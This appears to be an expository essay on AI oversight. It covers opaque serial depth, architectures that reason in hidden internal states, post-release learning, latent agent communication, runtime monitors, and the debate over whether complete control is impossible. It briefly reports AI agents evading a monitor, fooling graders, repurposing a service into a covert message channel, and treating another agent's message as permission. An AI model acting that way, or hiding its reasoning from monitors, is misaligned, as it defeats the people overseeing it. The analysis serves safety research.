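They treat a model as a circuit, a network of simple operations that each take one or two numbers and produce another. The depth of a circuit is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output. Many circuits can compute the same function *f*, so the depth of a model is the depth of the shallowest one:

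Depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* of (max over paths *P* in *C* of Length(*P*))

The minimum covers only circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the model's number of parameters. Without this limit, almost any model could look shallow, because a huge table could list the right output for every input.

Depth measures how many steps have to happen one after another, not how much computing the model does. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions but has a depth of only 10, because a circuit can add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on.

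Some points in the computation are *interpretable*, meaning that people can understand what they contain. The words in a chain of thought normally count. For each interpretable point *u*, let *f*ᵘ be the function that computes it from earlier interpretable points. The *opaque serial depth* of the whole computation is then

max over interpretable points *u* of Depth(*f*ᵘ)

In other words, it is the longest stretch of step-by-step computation that contains nothing a person can read.

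If each layer counts as one step, a model with 100 layers makes about 100 unseen steps before it has to write a token (a word or piece of a word). If it writes 1,000 tokens, it makes about 100,000 steps, but no unseen stretch is longer than about 100. If the model instead carries its internal state forward from token to token and nobody can read that state, the unseen stretch grows to about 100,000 steps, although the total amount of work is the same.

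A real layer contains many operations. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from Redwood Research, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with *L* layers, *d* numbers in each activation and a text of *S* tokens:

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

The half-brackets mean "round up". With 100 layers, 8,192 numbers per activation and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Carrying the state forward unread over 1,000 tokens would raise the depth to 8.6 million.

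Making an ordinary transformer bigger has much less effect on its depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits on depth for four of Google's Gemma 3 models. The largest has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its limit is only 2.6 times as high (11,662 against 4,490). Sheffield and colleagues found no openly available chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000.

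A model with low depth can still write unreadable reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues count text as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, even if later training has turned it into gibberish. This definition lets a developer calculate depth before training starts. Depth also measures what a model could do out of sight, not what it does. A shallow model may need only one pass through its layers to decide to cheat, while a deep one may use its extra steps for arithmetic.

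#### Architectures of 2026

Several designs from 2026 let more of a model's reasoning go unread. The clearest example is the full-bandwidth transformer, developed at Microsoft and two universities (Wang, Cai and colleagues, *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, 2026). An ordinary model computes a long list of numbers in its top layer and uses it to choose the next token, but only the token goes back to the bottom layer. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, a token carries at most 17 bits of information, whereas a list of 2,048 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up 32,768 bits. The full-bandwidth transformer feeds back the list as well as the token.

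The model still writes ordinary text that a monitor can read, but it can now also send results back to its first layers for further processing without writing them out. Wang and colleagues found that their models often wrote shorter reasoning, as one would expect if some of it had moved into the internal state.

*T^2MLR* (2026) describes a variant that carries forward a state from the middle layers instead of the top. In *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026), a model writes a marker, reasons in its internal state, then writes a second marker and returns to text. A monitor can at least tell where the hidden reasoning begins and ends. The researchers trained the model partly by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers regardless of what happened between the markers.

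DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, drafts a whole passage and refines it over several rounds, passing internal states from each round to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that its opaque serial depth is up to 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if nobody can read those states, but only 1.1 times if people can. In normal use, the model takes about a third as many rounds as the 28.6 figure assumes. Google DeepMind's researchers report that they can often work out what the states contain. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that methods for reading such states can fully replace a written chain of thought, and expect them to work less well on larger models.

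The best-known case is OpenAI's Astra. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) describes reports that part of the model uses "recurrent depth", or looping, in which information passes through the same layers several times before the model writes its next token. Looping saves computing power. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 layers once, so looping can be harmless for supervision, but nothing in the design limits the number of loops to two.

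According to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and did not deny that the model uses looping. Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so depth could have doubled or tripled from one model to the next. That would be significant, but far smaller than the thousandfold increase in the example above.

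Researchers disagree about whether looping made Astra harder to monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI attributes the decline in monitorability to the model's greater capability, not its architecture. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, argues that a better model writes less because it makes fewer mistakes and needs to write out less of its working. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear but think greater depth may have contributed significantly. Two months after Astra's release, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that both better pretraining and some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing. This makes it hard to dismiss architecture as a cause, but it does not show how much of Astra's decline came from looping.

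### Learning after release

Tests before release provide evidence about the version tested, but a system that keeps learning soon differs from that version. ISO/IEC recognise this difficulty by setting separate controllability requirements for continuous learning systems.

Suppose a company's tests give good evidence that a customer-service agent fails in less than 1% of cases. That night the agent updates its weights, the numbers it learned in training, using the day's conversations. The update may have improved the agent, but the tests no longer show that its failure rate is below 1%. If each nightly update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, and nobody fixes these faults, the chance that the agent has none after 69 updates is 0.99⁶⁹, or about 50%.

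The problem grows if the agent learns separately for each customer. A company that sells it to 1,000 shops will soon be responsible for 1,000 slightly different agents. An incident in one shop then reveals less about the others, and a fix that works in one may fail in another.

Supervision also depends on how a system stores what it learns. Today's agents usually keep their memories as text. If an agent has noted that "the finance team approves anything under $500", a supervisor can read the note, see that it is wrong and delete it. Taylor (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, warns that future systems may instead store memories as lists of numbers or keep updating their weights between sessions. The supervisor could then see that something had changed but not what the agent had learned.

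Unreadable memory that lasts from one session to the next also removes any fixed limit on opaque serial depth. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, a model can retrieve an unreadable result, work on it further and store it again any number of times. Sheffield and colleagues similarly count weight updates during a task as adding to a system's depth, but not training between tasks, which they regard as separate from the system's own reasoning. This is reasonable for measuring hidden reasoning, but an agent can then have a low depth even after training between tasks has changed it so much that none of its earlier tests still apply.

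Learning after release therefore mainly weakens the supervisor's judgement, because the supervisor may see everything the agent does but no longer know what to expect from it. The simplest remedy is to collect the updates, apply them to a copy of the agent once a month and test the copy before it replaces the old version. The agent then takes up to a month longer to learn from its mistakes.

### Long tasks and many copies

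An agent may write more than a supervisor has time to read, even if all of it is readable. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* gives a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Time horizons have grown rapidly from model to model.

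If a company runs 1,000 copies of such a model and each does one 12-hour task a day, they do 12,000 hours' worth of skilled work. If checking the work takes a tenth as long as doing it, the company would need 1,200 hours of review a day, or 150 people working eight-hour shifts.

Long tasks also make it harder to recognise harm that builds up from steps that each look ordinary. An agent might copy a database to a test server in its first hour and open that server to the public in its tenth.

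Running many copies does have one advantage for supervisors. Copies of the same model tend to share its faults, so people can discover a common fault by examining a few of them, then correct every copy in the same way. The number of runs they need to sample depends on how common the fault is, and hardly at all on whether the company carries out ten thousand or a million runs a day. But random sampling offers little protection against rare faults, as the example of the fleet of agents showed.

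### Agents that exchange internal states

Agents working together mostly send each other text. They could instead pass on their activations directly, without the sender having to put everything into words and the recipient having to reconstruct it. *T^2MLR* cites several recent studies of such "latent communication".

According to Sheffield and colleagues, the depth of a group of agents depends on its longest chain of unreadable states. Suppose ten agents, each with 100 layers, work on a problem in turn, and each makes one pass through its layers. If they pass the problem on in readable text, the longest unreadable chain is about 100 steps. If they pass on their internal states instead, the chain is about 1,000 steps and grows each time the problem goes round the group again.

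In the attack on Hugging Face, investigators could read the message "GO" and see that another agent had taken it as permission. If the agents had exchanged activations instead of text, a supervisor could still have recorded which agents communicated and when, but the messages themselves would have been long lists of numbers.

Unreadable messages also make it harder to intervene precisely. A program that filters text can block one dangerous instruction and let the rest through. If nobody can tell which message contains the instruction, the operator has to cut off all communication between the agents, which also stops their useful work.

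Depth is a poor measure of this loss in one important case. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not change if agents that already reason at length in their internal states stop communicating with each other in text, even though those messages might have been the best remaining evidence of what the agents were planning.

### Released weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers, alter it and pass it on. Each copy may be controllable in the ISO/IEC sense, because whoever runs it can monitor it and switch it off. But the developer has no control point on any of these copies and usually doesn't know how many exist.

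The loss of control matters most when somebody discovers a flaw. The developer of an online service can replace the model for every customer at once, whereas the developer of a published model can only release a corrected version and ask people to switch. If 10,000 organisations run the model and 95% of them switch, 500 flawed copies remain in use, probably including those of anybody who found the flaw useful. Theft of a model has a similar effect, except that the developer may not know that copies exist.

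Publishing a model's weights makes it easier for outside researchers to study but takes away the developer's power to control it. Researchers can examine the model's activations, build their own probes and calculate its depth. Sheffield and colleagues could calculate depths for open models, but could only guess at those of the leading closed ones. This may be a good exchange for a weak model, but it is much harder to justify for one that can break into computer systems, because researchers may find dangers after it is too late to withdraw the model.

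### Lost connections and momentum

Some limits on supervision are unrelated to a system's intelligence, such as a broken communication link, which ISO/IEC name as one reason a system may be out of control. A common precaution is to have the system enter a safe state automatically if it receives no signal from its controller for a set time. If that time is short, the system stops whenever the connection falters, but setting it longer lets a faulty system keep running for longer.

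The precaution also requires a safe state that the system can reach without help. A delivery robot that loses its connection on a pavement can stand still, but a drone has to find somewhere to land, so it must be able to choose a suitable place when nobody can correct its choice.

Distance delays a command even when the link works. A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on the planets' positions. If a rover starts to slide down a slope, a command from Earth cannot arrive until at least six minutes later, because the rover's signal must reach Earth before operators can send the command back. Better operators or software on Earth cannot shorten this delay.

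Momentum delays the effect of a command after it has arrived. A vehicle moving at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of

*v*² / 2*a*

to stop. At 30 metres per second, or 108 kilometres an hour, a car that slows by 6 metres per second every second travels another 75 metres. Even a perfect supervisor who reacted instantly could not save someone standing 50 metres ahead. Halving the speed cuts the distance to about 19 metres, so the designer or operator can create room for supervision that the supervisor could not create in an emergency.

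### Given by the technology or chosen by developers

*Loss of Oversight*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in May 2026, is the most extensive study of how AI may become harder to supervise. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities. They identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade, based on the interviews, published research and their own analysis.

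Each problem has a rating for likelihood and severity. "Likely", for example, means a 55 to 75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI systems fully automate AI research. These ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements, and the number of problems listed does not measure the danger, since several could have the same cause. The more important conclusion is that present methods work largely because today's systems happen to have convenient properties, such as reasoning and storing memories in text. Developers do not routinely check many of these properties, so some could disappear without anyone noticing.

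The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning, which takes place in a model's internal state and never appears as text, will replace written reasoning. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that such a change would remove one of the strongest sources of oversight.

Technical work published since May has made the change look more feasible. One obstacle is that a model that carries its state forward has to process a text one token at a time, whereas developers train ordinary transformers on all of a text's tokens in parallel. Wang and colleagues avoided this by running the whole text through the model a few times, passing states one position along each time. A version trained with at most two passes became unstable when it ran for longer, but using three passes in just 3% of the training batches solved the problem. Their models had only about a billion parameters,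 however, so the method could still fail at the scale of the leading systems.

A developer might say, with some evidence, that limits like these come with the technology and that supervisors have to accept them. Pachocki told critics that chains of thought may become harder to read for reasons that do not depend on architecture. OpenAI's November study supports him by linking reasoning without text to lower *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of this link. Since lower perplexity is one of the main aims of pretraining, a developer can hardly avoid this problem without giving up some progress.

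The opposite view is that most of the limits are design choices that involve trade-offs. Korbak and colleagues took this view in 2025 when they urged developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper.

Wang and colleagues found that their full-bandwidth transformers matched or came close to ordinary ones trained on roughly 1.5 times as many tokens, but their method also uses more computing power per token. In one of their experiments, 75% of the batches went through the model once, 22% twice and 3% three times, an average of 1.28 passes. If these proportions are typical, an ordinary model of similar quality would take about 17% more computing power to train, since 1.5 / 1.28 ≈ 1.17. It would also need 50% more text and would often write longer reasoning when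 used. On some tasks the full-bandwidth models' advantage was much greater, close to that of training on five times as many tokens. Even so, for an agent with access to a bank's accounts, readable reasoning seems worth roughly this much extra computing and text.

Developers may also be able to restore some of the monitorability a model has lost. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. Bakker, Anwar and their colleagues tested it on three models whose chains of thought had become less useful, including one that had learned to evade a monitor, and monitorability improved in every case. The researchers had created these problems deliberately, so naturally occurring ones may be harder to correct. A more informative chain of thought also would not make an unreadable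 internal state readable, although it might make that state matter less.

Most of these properties are the result of people's decisions, as the second view holds. Someone decides to publish a model's weights, to let an agent learn every night, or to have agents exchange activations instead of words. But nobody can change the speed of light, and the link between general capability and unwritten reasoning may prove almost as hard to change.

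Properties that the developer chooses can be fixed for everyone else. A hospital that rents an AI agent cannot change the agent's architecture, and a supervisor on the night shift can only decide whether to use it. The time to object is therefore before the developer builds the system or the hospital signs the contract.

Competition can also make a choice hard to sustain. Several of the experts Kahn consulted worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would follow its precedent and go further. A company that pays 17% more to keep its model's reasoning readable may lose customers to one that does not, but if all companies bore the same cost, none would be at a disadvantage. The following table lists the main options for each property and their costs.

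| Property | What it mainly weakens | What developers or operators can do | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Having time | Set automatic pauses and rate limits | Slower work and some needless halts |
| Hidden reasoning | Seeing | Use designs that have to reason in text | More training and longer reasoning |
| Learning after release | Judging | Apply updates in batches and test each batch | Slower learning and repeated testing |
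| Long tasks and many copies | Judging | Add checkpoints, sample runs or use fewer copies | Less work per day |
| Exchange of internal states | Seeing and commanding | Require agents to communicate in text | Slower communication and some lost detail |
| Released weights | Commanding, for the developer | Offer the model only as an online service | Less outside research and adaptation |
| Lost connections | Commanding | Build in a safe state that the system can reach alone | Unnecessary stops |
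| Distance and momentum | Having time | Lower the speed and leave wider margins | Slower service |

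## Arguments that complete control is impossible

Each option in that table reduces a risk but has drawbacks, and none removes the risk entirely. Some researchers think nothing could, because complete control of an advanced AI system is impossible in principle. Complete control means that the controller can always get the behaviour they want from the system and prevent any they don't want.

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects arguments from many fields that complete control is impossible. It also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who distinguishes between things people call impossible because a mathematical proof rules them out, given certain axioms, and things they call impossible because they can't see a way to do them. Control theory, cybernetics and the theory of computation all contain impossibility proofs. The dispute is mostly about whether the axioms describe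 AI systems and the people who supervise them.

### Control theory

Rudolf Kalman's conditions apply to linear systems, which engineers can describe with two equations:

d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu*

*y* = *Cx*

Here *x* lists the system's *n* state variables, *u* is the controller's input and *y* is what the controller can measure. As before, the system is controllable exactly when the matrix [*B*, *AB*, …, *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*] has rank *n*. It is observable exactly when the matrix with the rows *C*, *CA*, …, *CA*ⁿ⁻¹ has rank *n*. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns, or equivalently its rows, that are linearly independent.

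Suppose two separate water tanks drain at rates proportional to their levels, and an operator has an inflow valve on tank 1 only:

d*x*₁/d*t* = −*ax*₁ + *u*

d*x*₂/d*t* = −*bx*₂

*B* is then the column (1, 0) and *AB* is the column (−*a*, 0). One is a multiple of the other, so the controllability matrix has rank 1, not 2. The operator can raise the level in tank 1 but has no influence on tank 2. If the only gauge is also on tank 1, the observability matrix has rank 1 too, and the operator cannot work out the level in tank 2.

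If tank 1 drains into tank 2, *AB* becomes (−*a*, *a*), the rank rises to 2, and one valve controls both levels. A single gauge can also reveal both levels if it is on tank 2, but on tank 1 it would show nothing about tank 2.

Yampolskiy cites uncontrollable and unobservable states as evidence that people cannot fully control advanced AI. The argument holds only if complete control requires the ability to bring every part of a system into any chosen state, and if every advanced AI system has some part that no input can steer.

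A system can be safe without meeting Kalman's definition, which requires that every part can be steered. Tank 2, for example, drains by itself, so it needs no valve if the only danger is an overflow. Control theorists call a system stabilisable if the parts that nobody can steer settle on their own. Similarly, an operator may be unable to set an agent's activations to chosen values, but this hardly matters if ending the program clears them.

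Kalman's conditions show that some systems have a part that their inputs cannot control, but not that every advanced AI system has one. An engineer whose system fails Kalman's test can often correct this by adding an input, such as another valve on a set of water tanks. Passing the test does not guarantee control in practice, because the test puts no limit on the input. For example, it allows a negative inflow, but a real inflow valve cannot draw water out of a tank.

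The rank test requires fixed matrices, so it cannot settle whether a language model is controllable. The effect of a word on a model depends on all the text before it, which grows with every token, and the model usually chooses its tokens partly at random. Researchers have therefore studied which outputs a user can reach. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) examines the outputs that prompts of a given length can produce and reports a log-linear relationship between prompt length and its measure of controllability. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) calls a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text leads the model to that sentence almost surely within a limited number of steps.

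This is an odd definition for a supervisor to adopt, because a supervisor mostly wants some outputs to be unreachable, whatever anyone types. A model that can produce any meaningful sentence can produce instructions for making a poison, and the person who finds the right prompt may not be an authorised controller.

These arguments don't count against partial control. In the example of the separate tanks, the operator can still control tank 1 when the rank is 1, and can tell from the equations which tank needs another valve.

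### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In the 1950s, the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby described control as a kind of game in which a disturbance occurs, a regulator responds, and the disturbance and response together determine the outcome. Ashby assumed that the same response to two different disturbances leads to two different outcomes. Under this assumption, a regulator with fewer responses than there are disturbances cannot keep the outcome constant.

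Suppose a dial has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and a fault can leave the pointer at any of them. The operator wants the pointer at 0, but she can only turn it forwards by 0, 1, 2 or 3 places. She can bring it to 0 from 5, 6, 7 or 0. From 1, 2, 3 or 4 she cannot reach 0, but she can always reach 4. She can therefore limit the outcomes to two, 0 and 4. No strategy leaves fewer, because each of her four responses leads to a given position from only one starting point, so at most four of the eight faults can end in the same place.

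In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses, here 8 / 4 = 2. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a web page on cybernetics, gives the law in logarithms:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the *variety* of the outcomes, disturbances and responses. If variety is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities, the dial's outcomes have a variety of at least 3 − 2 = 1 bit, which again means two outcomes. K stands for buffering, passive protection that absorbs disturbances before the regulator has to respond. If a peg stops the pointer from landing on 1, 2, 3 or 4, K is 1 and the operator can always get back to 0. A sandbox helps the supervisor of an AI agent in the same way, by removing many possible actions at once.

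The law is an argument against complete control only if one assumes that an advanced AI system can do far more different things than its supervisors can respond to. In that case, some outcomes would always be outside their control.

The counting is correct, but the assumption behind it fails for the most familiar intervention, unplugging the machine. An unplugged machine is off whatever it was doing before, so this one response can deal with any number of disturbances, as long as "off" is a safe state.

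The added premise is also based on the wrong count. A supervisor needs only as many different responses as the system's acts require, which can be far fewer than the system's whole variety of acts, or even the number of dangerous ones. Suppose an agent can issue 10,000 different commands, of which 500 are dangerous. If 450 of these only need blocking and the other 50 also require someone to revoke the agent's password, the supervisor needs three responses: allow, block, and block and revoke. Similarly, a thermostat can handle many kinds of weather just by turning the heating on and off.

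A supervisor who has the right three responses must still be able to tell which commands are dangerous. Yampolskiy supports this point with a theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby, which says that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. He argues that people cannot model a superintelligence and therefore cannot control one. But the theorem allows the model to leave out details that don't affect the choice of response. Someone who controls a chess program by closing its window needs a model with only two states, open and closed. Relying on such a crude model would be much less safe with a system that has reasons to resist correction and can disguise what it is doing.

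Ashby also pointed out a limit on regulators that respond only to errors. A thermostat turns the heating on after the room has become too cold. If it kept the temperature exactly constant, it would never get the signal it needs to work, so its control cannot be perfect. Supervisors who learn only from incidents have the same problem. But a thermostat can still keep a room comfortable, and supervisors can learn from planted cases and near misses before real harm occurs. Ashby's law rules out perfect control by a regulator with too few responses, but it doesn't determine how good imperfect control can be.

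### Undecidability

A supervisor would ideally recognise a dangerous program before running it. The difficulty is that in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use this result to show that no general test for harm can exist either:

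1. Suppose there is a test that always finishes and correctly determines whether any given program, with any given input, will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if and only if *T* halts.
4. The test for harm would therefore reveal whether *T* halts, for every *T* and *I*.
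5. Turing proved that no procedure can do this, so the test for harm cannot exist.

Henry Gordon Rice had proved a more general result in 1953. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others do not. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, and a simple procedure can check whether a program is longer than a page or contains a particular command.

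To apply their proof to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can simulate any program, receives the state of the world as input, and has at least one possible action that harms people. They define containing such a system as preventing it from acting when its program would cause harm and allowing it to act otherwise, and they conclude that no single algorithm can do this for every such system.

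#### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

The main reply is *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. It argues that the lack of a test for all programs does not prevent engineers from proving that a particular program is safe, especially one they have written to be easy to check. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. CSER adds that engineers could in principle build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs.

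Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They accept that formal verification works for highly restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling, but argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change cannot be restricted in this way. That conclusion seems hasty. As CSER notes, people with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, yet they can work on epidemics without being free to run every possible program. An AI system might write programs in a general-purpose language but have to submit each one for checking before running it.

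Yampolskiy answers replies like CSER's with an estimate. A leading machine learning conference may draw 10,000 people, while its safety workshop draws about 100. He estimates that even if each safety researcher is ten times as productive as the others, the chance that they build the first general AI is only about 9%. He concludes that people will probably have to deal with an "arbitrary" AI, but he uses the word differently from Rice's theorem, where a test for arbitrary programs has to work for every possible program. A system built by careless people is still one particular system, which others can examine. They may well fail to determine whether it is safe, but Rice's theorem does not imply that they must fail.

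The busy beaver, an example Alfonseca and colleagues use to support their own case, best illustrates the difference. A busy beaver is a very simple program, a Turing machine with *n* internal states that starts on a blank tape and writes as many symbols as any such machine can before halting. No general algorithm can identify busy beavers. In 2021, researchers had identified them only for machines with up to four states, and about 40 five-state machines remained unresolved.

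*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled the five-state case by determining whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Most were handled by "deciders", programs that each work for a large family of machines, while 13 needed individual proofs. The longest run of any machine that halts is 47,176,870 steps. In 1990, the computer scientist Allen Brady had predicted that nobody would ever prove this. Every one of these machines has now been settled even though there is still no universal decider.

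Their work also shows how hard a particular case can be. One of the 13 machines runs for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into an endless loop. Blanchard and colleagues list some six-state machines whose behaviour they believe is already mathematically hard to determine. They also cite a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics. If those axioms are consistent, the machine never halts, but this cannot be proved from the axioms. A supervisor therefore cannot count on being able to check every program. CSER's reply works best for programs designed to be checked, and CSER accepts that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice.

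#### Refusing doubtful programs

Alfonseca and colleagues require a test to give the right answer every time. A cautious supervisor can instead use a test that sometimes answers "don't know", and refuse to run any program that gets that answer. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a test of this kind that never approves a harmful program. It implies only that the supervisor will also have to refuse some harmless ones.

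This already works in ordinary computing. In a technique called proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program also supplies a proof that it obeys a security policy, and a computer checks the proof before running the program. The check is mechanical even when the proof is hard to find. However, a useful program without a proof does not run. A supervisor who refuses every program is safe from harmful ones but gets no work done, so the practical value of a cautious test depends on how many useful programs it approves.

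Alfonseca and colleagues also mention approximate tests, with which people would, in the best case, have to accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". This is a much weaker claim than their paper's title, "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained", suggests. An error rate of one in a trillion is positive, and most supervisors would gladly accept it. However, nobody has shown how to achieve such a rate for a system that acts in the open world, where it is often unclear what counts as harm.

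#### Stopping a run

A supervisor can sometimes prevent a harmful action without predicting whether a program will attempt it. Suppose an agent writes a program that checks even numbers one by one, starting at 4, and deletes the company's customer database if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. To predict whether the program will ever delete the database, a supervisor would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742. But a monitor can let the program run and block the deletion if the program attempts it.

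Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what monitors of this kind can guarantee. His monitors watch a program's steps as it runs and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. They know what has happened so far but not what the program will do later or might have done instead. Schneider proved that they can enforce only *safety properties*, rules that no "bad thing" ever happens. A rule of this kind has to satisfy three conditions:

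- Each run obeys or breaks the rule by itself, regardless of what happens in other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can make up for it.
- If a run breaks the rule, it does so after a finite number of steps.

For example, a monitor can enforce the rule "send no messages after reading a file" by tracking only whether the program has read a file. It allows every message until the program reads one, then stops the program at its first attempt to send a message.

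| Rule | Can such a monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No messages after reading a file | Yes | It can stop the program before the message goes out |
| Every customer who pays eventually gets the service | No | Stopping the program does not provide the service |
| Nobody waits more than 1,000 program steps for a file | Yes | It can stop the program before step 1,001 |
| Nobody waits more than 10 seconds for a file | No | It cannot stop the clock |
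| Messages reveal nothing about a secret | Not exactly | This depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different |

When a monitor cannot enforce a rule, it can often enforce a stricter one instead. For example, banning all messages after a system reads a file prevents messages from leaking the file's contents, but it also blocks harmless messages.

The guarantee holds only if the monitor can stop the program, the program cannot tamper with the monitor, and the rule covers every way of doing what it forbids. Schneider warns that a system may contain many ways to send a message, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target". OpenAI's agents found one when they turned a service for installing software into a message board.

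Stopping a run therefore avoids the undecidability problem for acts that people can list and a monitor can recognise. It does not work for a rule as broad as "never harm anyone", because the harm may follow long after a step that seemed harmless. A monitor that can only stop actions also cannot make a system do its job. In a hospital, it could block an excessive dose of a drug but could not ensure that the patient gets the right dose on time. Computer scientists have since proved that monitors able to insert and suppress actions can enforce more kinds of rules, though this requires a way to determine which actions to insert.

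### Yampolskiy's argument from the kinds of control

Yampolskiy's own argument would apply even to a system whose behaviour people could predict. He distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it predicts a workout would be good for them.

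Yampolskiy argues that none of these four kinds of control can guarantee both safety and control. Explicit control is incomplete because some orders are impossible to obey, and unsafe because people give bad orders. Delegated control leaves the machine in charge. The other two lie between these extremes and trade some of one property for the other. He concludes that people can have either safety or control only by giving up some of the other, and can never have both with 100% certainty.

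His proof that explicit control is incomplete uses the order "Disobey!" A system that obeys this order is disobeying, and one that disobeys it is obeying, so he argues that the system is out of control either way. The paradox does show that no system can carry out every sentence phrased as an order. But a system that answers "invalid command" and waits for the next order is still under control. Under the ISO/IEC definition, a system need only accept and execute its controller's instructions, and it is out of control when it cannot carry out *feasible* ones. A car whose only controls are a wheel and two pedals cannot even receive the order "Disobey!", and this does not reduce the driver's control.

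The point that people give bad orders is much stronger. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of the field, agrees that control is not sufficient for safety, since people often make unsafe choices. Yampolskiy presents this as a dilemma about malicious users: either they can control the system, which is dangerous, or nobody can. Passwords and permissions weaken the dilemma because they let a system obey some people and not others. A company can also require two people to approve a dangerous order. These measures fail if all the authorised people are malicious, or if a thief has their passwords.

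Yampolskiy opposes delegating decisions to a superintelligent adviser. He argues that it would be useful only if its values were better than ours, and therefore different, so it would either impose its values on us or replace us with people who shared them. But an adviser that shares our values can still be useful because it knows more. Patients delegate decisions to surgeons who also want them to recover, and they can withdraw consent, at least before the operation. Delegation is more dangerous when people can no longer reverse it, for instance because they have forgotten how to do the work themselves.

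The claim about the two kinds in the middle is the weakest part of the argument. Yampolskiy holds that more autonomy for the system means less safety, and he illustrates this with a graph but does not prove it. In his own example, however, the car that pulls over at a safe place has more autonomy than the one that stops in the middle of the motorway, and it is safer. A designer can also combine the kinds of control, for example in a car that interprets spoken requests sensibly but always obeys a red emergency button literally. The combination gives no certainty, but such a car may be safer and easier to control than one that uses only one of the four kinds.

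#### Critics of the impossibility claim

Yampolskiy quotes several people who think the problem is solvable, and complains that they offer opinions rather than proofs. Yudkowsky, though pessimistic about people solving it in time, argues that calling a friendly AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute. The claim therefore needs strong proof, and quoting impossibility theorems from many fields does not provide it. Yampolskiy's list includes results on voting and fairness, for example, but elections still work well enough for many purposes even though no voting system meets every reasonable demand.

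The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that it is impossible. Baumann, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, puts the chance of success at about 80%, partly because designers can set an artificial agent's goals and need only one method that works. This estimate covers only alignment with a system's operators in a narrow sense, and it assumes more freedom to set goals than developers have had so far. Developers mostly shape a model's goals through training, which can teach it something they didn't intend, as when Anthropic's model learned to fool its graders.

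Yampolskiy replies to the hopeful view by focusing on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that a program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable. Most real systems lie between these extremes, and he leaves the average case for future work. His argument therefore gives little guidance on how much control people can have over the systems they use today.

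### How much incomplete control is worth

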